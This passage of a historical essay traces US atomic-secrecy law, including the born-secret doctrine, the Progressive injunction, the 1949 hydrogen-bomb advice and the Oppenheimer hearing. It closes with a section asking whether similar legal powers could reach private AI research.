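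| Test for release | Publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security | Publication would not bring "undue risk" |
| Review of what is still secret | "From time to time" | Continuous |
| Disclosure by authorised people, whatever their motive | No separate offence | Fine of up to $2,500 |
| Time to report a weapons invention | 60 days | 90 days |

The "undue risk" test let the AEC weigh the benefits of publication against the dangers, and the agency later released a great deal about reactors. From 1955 it also gave companies permits to see secret data for civilian work. Congress let the AEC and the Defense Department move information on the military use of weapons into a new category, later called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

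### Secret without a stamp

Ordinary government secrecy starts with a decision. An official with authority under a presidential order judges that releasing some information could damage national security, and classifies it. Until then the information is not secret. Officials also have little power under these orders over private work. President Carter's order of 1978, for example, did not let them classify private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it. (A separate law allowed secrecy orders on private patent applications.)

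With Restricted Data, Congress classified whole subjects in advance. Any new information within those subjects is secret from the start, and officials can only decide whether to release it. Quist notes that someone still has to judge whether a particular idea fits the definition, so officials have more discretion than the theory suggests.

The definition made practical sense in 1946 because most of what Americans knew about making bombs and plutonium came from the Manhattan Project and was already secret. But the AEC had to review hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before it could release them, and it took more than a year to release any substantial amount. In August 1948 it lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Work on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained restricted.

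In 1953 the AEC's director of classification told Congress that information on power reactors was "'born' classified". At the same hearings Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of the New York City bar association, argued that atomic data should be "born free", except for subjects Congress listed, such as weapons. A panel that reported to Congress in 1956 also wanted to limit the doctrine to weapons. The AEC replied that this would let the military decide whether to classify the reactor technology it developed. Congress did not change the law.

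### A physicist at home

If a physicist working at home in 1950, with no clearance or public money, had devised a new way to detonate an atomic bomb, her idea would have been Restricted Data under the AEC's reading of the law before she finished writing it down.

She may do the work and write it up for herself. Congress banned unauthorised people from making atomic weapons, but said expressly that the ban did not cover research on them. She can probably keep her notes too. Energy Department officials told the House committee in 1980 that no law prohibited the mere possession of Restricted Data. Quist thinks people without clearance might not be allowed to keep what they had invented, but the 1946 Act punished people for acquiring Restricted Data only if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

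Telling anyone is riskier. If she describes the idea to a discreet colleague, she has passed on Restricted Data, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that she had reason to expect any harm. That would be much easier to show if she sent it to a journal that Soviet physicists read, and she could get ten years even if she only wanted credit for the discovery. The government could also ask a court to stop the journal from printing it.

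The Act's patent rules bar her from patenting the idea if it is useful only in weapons, and they require her to report it to the government. The law may also forbid her to tell the public.

Critics of the doctrine read Restricted Data to mean only information that the government owns or controls. Under that reading, she could publish the design but would still have to report it to the AEC, because the patent section applies to "any person" who makes such an invention.

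### The Philadelphia Story

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a real case that began before the Act existed. In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania decided to work out how the bomb functioned. They had spent the war on radar and had signed no secrecy agreement with the Manhattan Project. Led by the physicist William Stephens, they gave one another seminars based on pre-war papers and the government's Smyth Report, and turned their notes into a book to show that there was no secret to keep.

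Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, sent the book to two reviewers, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, then agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript. The problem was in chapter 11, which described setting off a bomb by "implosion", squeezing the core from all sides until it was dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb used this design, and the government kept even the word "implosion" secret until 1951.

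Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, saw at once that if the government asked the authors to delete the passage on implosion, it would confirm that they had guessed correctly. He urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work.

Groves's office did not take this advice. The head of its declassification office visited Philadelphia twice in July 1946 and alleged that the authors had seen secret reports. Stephens answered that their figure for plutonium production came from an interview with Bohr in the *New York Times*, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The authors offered to rewrite the section, but Groves wanted it removed, or the publisher would get a letter saying the War Department objected to the book. They gave in on condition that Groves write to say they were under no suspicion, but he never did.

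In January 1947 the AEC took over the case along with the new law. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, heard about the book over drinks with physicists at the university. He did not know that the authors had already agreed to the cut, and he feared that the AEC's members could be liable if the book appeared. The commissioners also worried that, if the section was Restricted Data, someone would have to recover the 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and seminar notes that the authors had sent out. The publisher had lost the list of recipients, so an FBI agent asked Stephens to write it out from memory. Stephens was reluctant until he knew what would happen to the people on it.

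The book appeared late in 1948, with chapter 11 stopping abruptly before the bomb design, and hardly anyone noticed. Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, then had to defend his part in it at a hearing on his security clearance.

The authors had shown that outsiders could work out an important secret, but they agreed to remove the proof, so the public never learned this. Groves had secured the cut before the Act was in force, using only the threat of a disapproving letter. The cut also kept very little from the Soviet Union, whose spies had supplied the same design.

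### *Scientific American*

In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist reports that the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Quist treats this as a case of privately generated Restricted Data. It is an imperfect example because Bethe had worked at Los Alamos, and the AEC could reasonably suspect that he was drawing on what he had learned there. The magazine complied, so no court had to consider whether the AEC could have forced it to.

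### Companies that owned their research

The AEC knew early on that its authority over private work was uncertain. In 1947 the Attorney General told it that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private research. He suggested removing any doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" of the information to the Act. The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing. For the next thirteen years the question hardly mattered, because nearly everyone who worked with Restricted Data did so under an AEC contract or permit and had accepted its rules.

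In 1960 several American companies proposed to work on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the uranium-235 a bomb needs. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research. The AEC did not want American companies to fall behind, but it feared that centrifuges would allow bomb material to be produced in small, easily hidden plants. So in 1961 it applied its permit rules to companies working on centrifuges even if they did not want any government data. The AEC was assuming, without quite saying so, that the companies' own results would be secret.

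The AEC's staff tried to state this openly in a regulation, Part 26. Their July 1964 draft said that Restricted Data included information from people who had never taken part in government atomic work. According to a history by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' report, the Justice Department was not convinced. Wayne Barrett, one of its lawyers, thought Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private ideas. The AEC's own expert, Franklin Parks, admitted "substantial merit" in Barrett's arguments, but answered that Congress in 1946 had been determined above all to protect the secret of the bomb.

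The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation once the AEC removed the references to criminal penalties. The AEC published it for comment in 1967, and the New York City bar association called its legal basis "fragile". The commissioners were still unconvinced after another round of revisions. They sent the legal questions out for further study in January 1969 and never issued Part 26.

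In the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked four companies with permits to stop their private centrifuge research. By then its contractors were well ahead of private industry, so it no longer saw much reason to share its data. All four companies stopped, although the AEC's lawyers could not agree on what gave it the power to decide whether private research could continue.

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the AEC about using powerful lasers to heat pellets of fuel until their nuclei fused. KMS was interested in controlled fusion, but the same physics could help in designing hydrogen bombs. As it had in the 1950s, the AEC negotiated contracts that paid nothing but gave it a legal basis for controlling the results. Its general counsel had objected two years earlier that negotiation was "an inappropriate method of governing".

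Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS's fusion company, spent ten years trying to patent a fuel pellet. He applied in July 1970, and that October the government put the application under a secrecy order, which it lifted in 1974. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. In June 1980 an appeals court reversed the decision. The court held that even if the pellet could count as a weapon, Congress had banned patents only on inventions useful solely in weapons. The Energy Department, which by then had inherited the AEC's secrecy powers, supported Brueckner.

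### *United States v. The Progressive*

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate secrecy in the hydrogen bomb programme. Morland was a former Air Force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing people, and pieced together a description of how the bomb worked. The editors thought the aura of secrecy kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons, and that printing the article would help to dispel it.

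Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory tell the story in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They had reviewed a draft for the magazine and later helped with its defence. The draft had serious technical errors and no dimensions, and they judged that a country starting from it would still need a programme costing billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publication, but one worried that it might make the bomb seem less formidable and encourage someone to try building one.

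The government learned of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A student who had been sent a draft gave it to Rathjens, who urged the editors not to print it and, when they refused, sent it to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted the final version and asked the department to check its accuracy. Instead, the government sued on 8 March 1979. A federal court temporarily stopped publication the next day, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction.

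The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had worked some of it out himself, because Congress had meant such information to be "classified at birth". It admitted that a small part of the information was scattered across public sources, but said that no publication had put together a correct description of the American design. To prove this, it filed a sworn statement from Defense Secretary Harold Brown that Morland had the basic principles right. Readers could now be sure that the article was broadly correct, which was Bradbury's problem again.

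Warren found that the article contained concepts no one had published before. He wrote that most judges, forced to choose between the right to life and freedom of the press, would choose the chance "to continue to breathe". He held that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad. He did not expressly discuss the born-secret doctrine, but he could hardly have ruled this way if the Act had not covered private work.

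Warren's choice between life and a free press assumed an answer to the disputed question of how much danger the article would add. The countries most able to use the article already had large weapons programmes, and a terrorist group could not have built a hydrogen bomb from it. But Warren had to decide quickly, senior officials had sworn to the danger, and publication could not be undone.

The magazine appealed. Wellerstein writes that the appeal judges were sceptical that something derived from readily available sources could be a secret. Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, had set out similar ideas in an 18-page letter to members of Congress and newspapers. The Energy Department classified the letter, and the government tried to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On 16 September 1979 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the whole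 letter, and the government dropped its case before the judges ruled. *The Progressive* was free to publish after about six months, the longest such restraint in American history according to DeVolpi and colleagues.

### Is the doctrine constitutional?

Warren's ruling was preliminary and no higher court reviewed it, so it carries little weight as precedent. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, made the fullest case against the doctrine. She argued that if the Act covers private ideas, it almost certainly violates the First Amendment. The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers harmless and useful information as well as dangerous information, so it could include material in an article presenting evidence that reactors were unsafe or that workers in weapons plants had more cancer.

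Cheh objected even more strongly to court orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that a court could block publication only if it threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. The Act has no such test. People outside the government also have trouble knowing what they may say, because much of what they would need to check is secret.

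The government replied that a good bomb design is as useful to another country if a private citizen invented it as if Los Alamos did, and that if an official has to read it before it can be restricted, the restriction may come too late. Parks had argued in 1965 that controlling such speech was a reasonable use of the government's power to defend the country. In 1980 the Energy Department said the doctrine was as vital as it had been after the war, because more countries and terrorist groups might now seek nuclear weapons.

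This is a good argument for keeping workable weapon designs secret, whoever produces them, but a much weaker one for a definition that includes every fact about using uranium to generate power. Congress could have written a narrower law, as Ruebhausen and the 1956 panel had urged.

Congress's intent in 1946 is harder to determine. The New York bar association claimed that the hearings never mentioned private data, but Patterson had complained to the Senate committee that the Espionage Act did not cover private discoveries. His complaint supports the government's reading. But Congress wrote "any person" into the rule on reporting inventions and left it out of the definition of Restricted Data, so it knew how to mention private people when it wanted to. The words "all data" can be read as the government reads them, but such a severe limit on speech should have a clearer basis.

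Under a 1998 Energy Department rule, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. According to Quist, the Secretary first used this power in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. Such information now needs something very like an act of classification, although legally it has been secret from the start.

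### Arguing in public

The born-secret doctrine made it harder for scientists to join policy debates, but other kinds of secrecy often hindered them more. In 1949, for example, government advisers wrote a report opposing development of the hydrogen bomb, and it stayed secret until 1974. Ordinary classification could have kept that report from the public without the doctrine. The doctrine added a risk for scientists who relied on published facts and their own reasoning, because officials could later decide that the result was secret.

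This happened several times during the *Progressive* case. On 25 April 1979 four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government had released classified information in its own court filings. The Energy Department classified their letter and did not release it until 19 March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case. It also classified a memorandum in which Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, discussed declassifying laser fusion research. Both documents concerned the government's use of secrecy, so the department was classifying criticism of its own conduct. It may have found real technical secrets in them, but that would not easily explain the long delay in releasing the Glenn letter, which a national publication had already printed in full.

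Scientists with clearances had more to lose than Morland or Hansen. They could be fined for disclosing Restricted Data even if they meant no harm, and they could lose their clearances and therefore their jobs. Livermore investigated DeWitt over information he had given in a sworn statement for the magazine's defence. Officials could therefore most easily silence the people best able to correct their technical claims. The pressure did not always work, and DeVolpi and his colleagues thanked Argonne and the Energy Department for not trying to stop their book.

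At the hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. "That may very well be true," Fygi answered. He denied that the department was deliberately trying to frighten scientists. The Justice Department waited until September 1980, a year after Hansen's letter appeared, to say that it would not prosecute anyone in the case.

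## How much influence did scientists keep after 1946?

In October 1949, all eight members of the General Advisory Committee who attended its meeting advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Unlike Szilard's petition, their advice reached Truman in time, but he went ahead anyway. Four years later, the Atomic Energy Commission moved to revoke the security clearance of Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee, partly because of that advice. Scientists had more success in limiting nuclear tests, because two presidents wanted their help and much of the evidence was public.

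### What the committee advised

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Teller and others wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so in principle the only limit on the bomb's size was what a plane or ship could carry.

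The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Conant, Fermi and Rabi, whether to start developing the hydrogen bomb at once. The committee estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But nobody yet had a working design, and only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked. The bomb would also need tritium, a very rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make.

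The members also weren't sure the bomb would be good value. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds (100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100). A hundred atomic bombs could therefore destroy more than four times the area that one Super with the same total energy could.

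Their moral objection was that the bomb was too big for almost any purpose except killing civilians. Conant, who in 1945 had suggested bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, wrote the majority statement, which six members signed. It said that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. The signers hoped American restraint would set an example.

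Fermi and Rabi used even stronger language in their minority statement, calling the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". But their position was conditional, and they wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

In the same report, the members asked the AEC to study new plants for bomb material and recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so their position was not pacifist. They thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super.

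The committee was also less united than its vote suggests. Seaborg, the ninth member, missed the vote because he was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the idea but could not conclude that the country should reject it.

In 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi told Stimson that they had no special competence in political and military problems. In 1949 they gave political and moral advice, although the law limited their committee to scientific and technical matters.

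### The case for the bomb

Teller's allies included Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley, Strauss on the AEC, and McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 Act and now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), a physicist who had worked on the weapon, recalls that before their campaign, Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviets had blockaded Berlin, and Mao's army had taken Peking, all in little more than a year.

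McMahon sent Truman a long letter answering the committee point by point. In his shorter *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy.

| Issue | General Advisory Committee | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation | Atomic bombs would be enough | McMahon: it would take about 143 of them to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles |
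| Morality | The Super belongs in a different category from the atomic bomb | McMahon: one big explosion is no worse than many small ones that do the same damage |
| American restraint | It might set an example | Strauss: the Kremlin would not believe it, and might end up with the only hydrogen bombs |
| A pledge without inspection | Fermi and Rabi: a test would probably be detectable | McMahon: America had insisted on strict international controls since 1946 |
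| Who should judge | The members gave political and moral advice | Strauss: military value was for the Defense Department to judge, and diplomatic effects for the State Department |

McMahon also accused the committee of inconsistency. He asked why it would single out the Super if the bomb added little to the existing arsenal, and how the bomb's military value could be doubtful if it was vastly more destructive. But a bomb can be far worse for civilians without being much more useful to an army, because few military targets cover 100 square miles. McMahon himself mentioned that Moscow and Leningrad were said to be only slightly larger than that.

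He and Strauss had a stronger case about the Soviet Union. Its physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and in August 1953 they tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. So the majority's hope of setting an example was probably unrealistic. The committee may still have been right that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, since the United States had more than a thousand of them by then.

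Strauss also reminded Truman that the Scientific Panel had recommended research on this kind of bomb in June 1945, and that some of its members now sat on the GAC.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They thought the military reasons for developing it "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections, but did not say what those objections were.

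### Seven minutes

On 9 November 1949, Lilienthal sent Truman the Atomic Energy Commission's views on the hydrogen bomb, with the General Advisory Committee's advice attached (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb: Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth, a physicist who had written the government's wartime history of the project. Strauss was at first the only commissioner to support it, according to Time's *The Atom*. Gordon Dean then joined him in proposing that the United States approach Moscow secretly and work on the bomb if that failed.

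The commissioners also warned that an all-out programme would need the support of scientists, who might not give it unless their leaders agreed with the policy. Rabi and Bacher had used the same bargaining power in 1943, but it did not last. Although some scientists refused to work on the bomb, Fermi helped with calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, and Bethe joined after the Korean War began.

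Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. According to Oxford University Press, Johnson sent Truman the Joint Chiefs' recommendation, bypassing the other two. Truman had already decided when all three met him on 31 January 1950, in a meeting Lilienthal timed at seven minutes.

That day, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, he left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department, giving the GAC no part in setting them. Formally, he had ordered only a study of whether the bomb was feasible, but in March he made the programme a matter of the highest urgency.

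When the AEC's General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, it had almost everything the petitioners of 1945 had lacked: legal standing, the facts, the agreement of the AEC's chairman, and three months before the President's decision. But it could only advise, and the Joint Chiefs, who wanted the bomb developed, could reach the President through the secretary of defense.

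The advisers were right to doubt the design they considered in 1949, which never worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. He told his security hearing in 1954 that it was "technically sweet". In November 1952 the United States tested a device based on the new design, which exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT.

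### A debate that few people could join

The public learned about the Super by accident. On 1 November 1949, two days after the GAC's meeting ended, Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the May-Johnson bill, appeared on the television programme *Court of Current Issues* to argue that atomic secrecy was not too strict. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that Johnson complained that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. He then said that the "top secret" they were so anxious to reveal was a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

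Hardly anyone noticed Johnson's remark until the *Washington Post* put it on the front page on 18 November. Truman was furious and told the Joint Committee to stop its leaks. He later told Lilienthal that without the remark they could have re-examined the question quietly, but that people were now so excited he had no choice but to go ahead. Wellerstein thinks the leak probably forced Truman's decision. It certainly hurried him, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he never had much doubt about what he would decide, and this seems more likely. The Joint Chiefs and the Joint Committee would have pressed him just as hard in private.

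Several people on both sides had wanted a public debate. The GAC asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the bomb's effects. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth wanted Truman to explain his decision to the country, and McMahon urged him to present the whole problem to the public. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep even the decision secret.

Truman announced very little beyond the decision, and he ordered officials to release no more information on the hydrogen bomb without his approval. In February a reporter asked Truman whether he agreed with McMahon that the country needed a soul-searching debate. According to a transcript from the American Presidency Project, Truman told the reporter to read a statement by Acheson.

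Secrecy also limited the debate inside the government. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the country had and never asked, according to The New York Review of Books. Without that number, he could not judge the committee's claim that the existing bombs were enough. Committee members could not publish their reasons. By the time their report came out in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of hydrogen bombs.

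### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the GAC when his term ended in 1952, but he kept his clearance as a consultant to the AEC. Strauss became the AEC's chairman in July 1953. That November William Borden, who had run the Joint Committee's staff under McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945, was now the AEC's general manager. On 23 December he sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges.

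Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives, and the money he had given to Communist causes before he joined the project. The most serious went back to 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but waited months to report the conversation and then gave security officers a false account. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged others from working on it.

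A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. Its members were Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. The AEC's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers lacked the clearance to see. The FBI also listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported them to Strauss. Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he himself would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

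All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal, but on 27 May they voted two to one against restoring his clearance, with Evans dissenting. Gray and Morgan wrote that they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and faulted him for not supporting the programme more enthusiastically. On 29 June the AEC upheld the result four to one, with Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissenting. Strauss and the majority cited defects in his character and his associations, and said they did not hold his opinions on the hydrogen bomb against him.

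Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb probably had a lot to do with the loss of his security clearance. Groves had cleared him in 1943 despite his Communist connections, and the AEC had reviewed his file and kept him on in 1947, when Strauss was already a commissioner. The main thing that had changed about Oppenheimer since then was his advice. Eisenhower had also tightened the security rules in 1953, and Oppenheimer's lie to security officers would have been a reasonable ground for concern under any rules, but officials had tolerated it for years while they needed him.

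The government did not need a hearing to stop taking Oppenheimer's advice. His consulting contract was due to expire the day after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) voted on his security clearance. Rabi, who had succeeded him as chairman of the AEC's General Advisory Committee, told the hearing board that if the government didn't want to consult Oppenheimer, it could just not consult him. By going further, the AEC made an example of him, whether or not it meant to.

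An adviser on nuclear weapons needs Restricted Data, which only people with a clearance may see. The government that receives the advice also grants the clearance, and can withdraw it without charging the adviser with a crime. A scientist who loses a clearance can still speak in public but can no longer check officials' claims against the secret figures. After 1954, advisers had good reason to soften their opinions to keep their clearances, but it is impossible to know how many did.

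On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the agency's own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

### Who held the bombs, and who could use them

The scientists' advice had more influence in the early dispute over who should keep the finished bombs. The armed forces argued that they could not rely on weapons they had never handled. Bradbury, at Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The GAC agreed in February 1948 that there were valid technical reasons to leave the bombs with the AEC for the time being, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

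Truman had a different reason for not giving the military the stockpile. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for it on 21 July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. Wellerstein (2025) takes the account of the meeting from Lilienthal's diary.

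In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave way slightly and let the military have nine complete weapons, which went to Guam. According to a review published by S-USIH, Wellerstein argues that this was part of an unspoken bargain in which Truman showed his support for the armed forces when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur.

Under Eisenhower, the AEC lost custody of most of the weapons it still held. New "sealed-pit" weapons came with their nuclear material already inside and needed much less expert care, so Bradbury's argument no longer applied. The armed forces also wanted weapons ready to use within minutes. The summary in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961, shows that transfers approved for 1960 and 1961 left the AEC with less than 10% of the stockpile.

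Having the bombs did not give the armed forces the right to use them. After Truman's order of 10 August 1945, nobody wrote a general rule on who could authorise an attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, by then Secretary of the Army, asked whether the Joint Chiefs could authorise one on their own initiative. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which reserved the decision for the President.

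In 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the President could authorise the bomb's use, but the rule rested on presidential directives. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, calls this announcement the first formal statement of the policy.

The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) listed the people whose views the President would want before using atomic weapons: the Joint Chiefs, the Secretaries of Defense and State, and the AEC's chairman. It also suggested consulting leaders of Congress if there was time. None of them had a veto, and the list did not include the GAC.

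### The test ban

Scientists had a better chance to influence policy on nuclear tests because governments could not keep fallout secret. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Anyone with the right equipment could measure fallout, and researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to look for strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds up in bone. The chemist Linus Pauling did not need secret data to argue against testing, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against it from more than 9,000 scientists.

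Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but until late 1957 he heard mostly from its opponents. Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to see him that June, and they told him that further tests would produce bombs with almost no fallout. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October, he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also moved a committee of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. For the first time since the war, scientists who disagreed with the AEC could regularly take their case to the President without going through the commission.

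Much of the argument over a test ban depended on whether the United States could detect cheating, a question on which physicists were the experts. A panel under Bethe studied it early in 1958, and that April the committee advised Eisenhower that stopping tests would be to America's advantage. Experts from East and West then met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions. Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and from late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no tests for almost three years.

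In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had pressed for it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 although Teller testified against it. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's willingness to sign probably mattered more than any scientist's advice. The arms race continued through underground tests, which the treaty allowed partly because experts still disagreed about how well seismographs could tell small explosions from earthquakes.

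Scientists also helped limit missile defences. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Scientific American* that an attacker could defeat the planned American system with cheap decoys. Their article needed only published physics, unlike Bethe's 1950 article in the same magazine, which was censored. Senators took up the argument, and in 1969 an attempt to block the system failed on a tied vote. In 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union limited each side to two defensive sites.

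The White House committee lasted only as long as presidents found it useful. Some of its members publicly opposed Richard Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

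## Could the state take authority over AI research by the same legal route?

The American government would need a new law to control AI research as completely as it controlled atomic energy after 1946. It has no general power to classify what a private company discovers about AI, or to take the company over. But it has narrower powers. In June 2026 it used one of them, export control, against Anthropic, a frontier AI laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models), and Anthropic's newest models went offline for 18 days.

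| In the 1940s | Closest equivalent for AI | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted Data | Classifying private AI research | A proposal; needs a new statute |
| Secret patent applications | Secrecy orders on AI patent applications | Exists, but misses methods that a company never tries to patent |
| Research contracts | Contracts with AI companies | Exists; a company can decline |
| Top priority for scarce materials | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Depends on Congress renewing the Act, most of which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 |
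| Government ownership of plants and materials | Taking over a laboratory, or making it hand over shares | Needs a new statute |
| AEC permission to make or hold bomb material | A licence to release a model | Needs a new statute; a 2026 order offers only voluntary early access |
| Security clearances | Export licences for foreign users and staff | Exists for technology; untested for people who only use a model online |

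### Classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a secrecy law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act might work. Agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside the government, and publishing it would carry much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. The purpose would be to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states, since restricting a finished model does little good if a published paper explains how to train another.

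Officials cannot take authority over AI research this way under the existing rules. The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company that takes a secret government contract accepts such rules for that work, but they don't cover its other research. Mark and Scher doubt that an agency could interpret an older law broadly enough to cover that research, because courts now expect Congress to grant such broad powers explicitly.

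The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Courts presume that banning a publication in advance is unconstitutional, and the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It would probably fail that test for a paper on a cheaper way to train models, since someone would still have to obtain the computing power, train a model and misuse it. The judge in the *Progressive* case did accept a long chain of events between an article and a disaster, but everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs existed and what they could do. Mark and Scher think a secrecy law may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is dangerous enough to justify the law.

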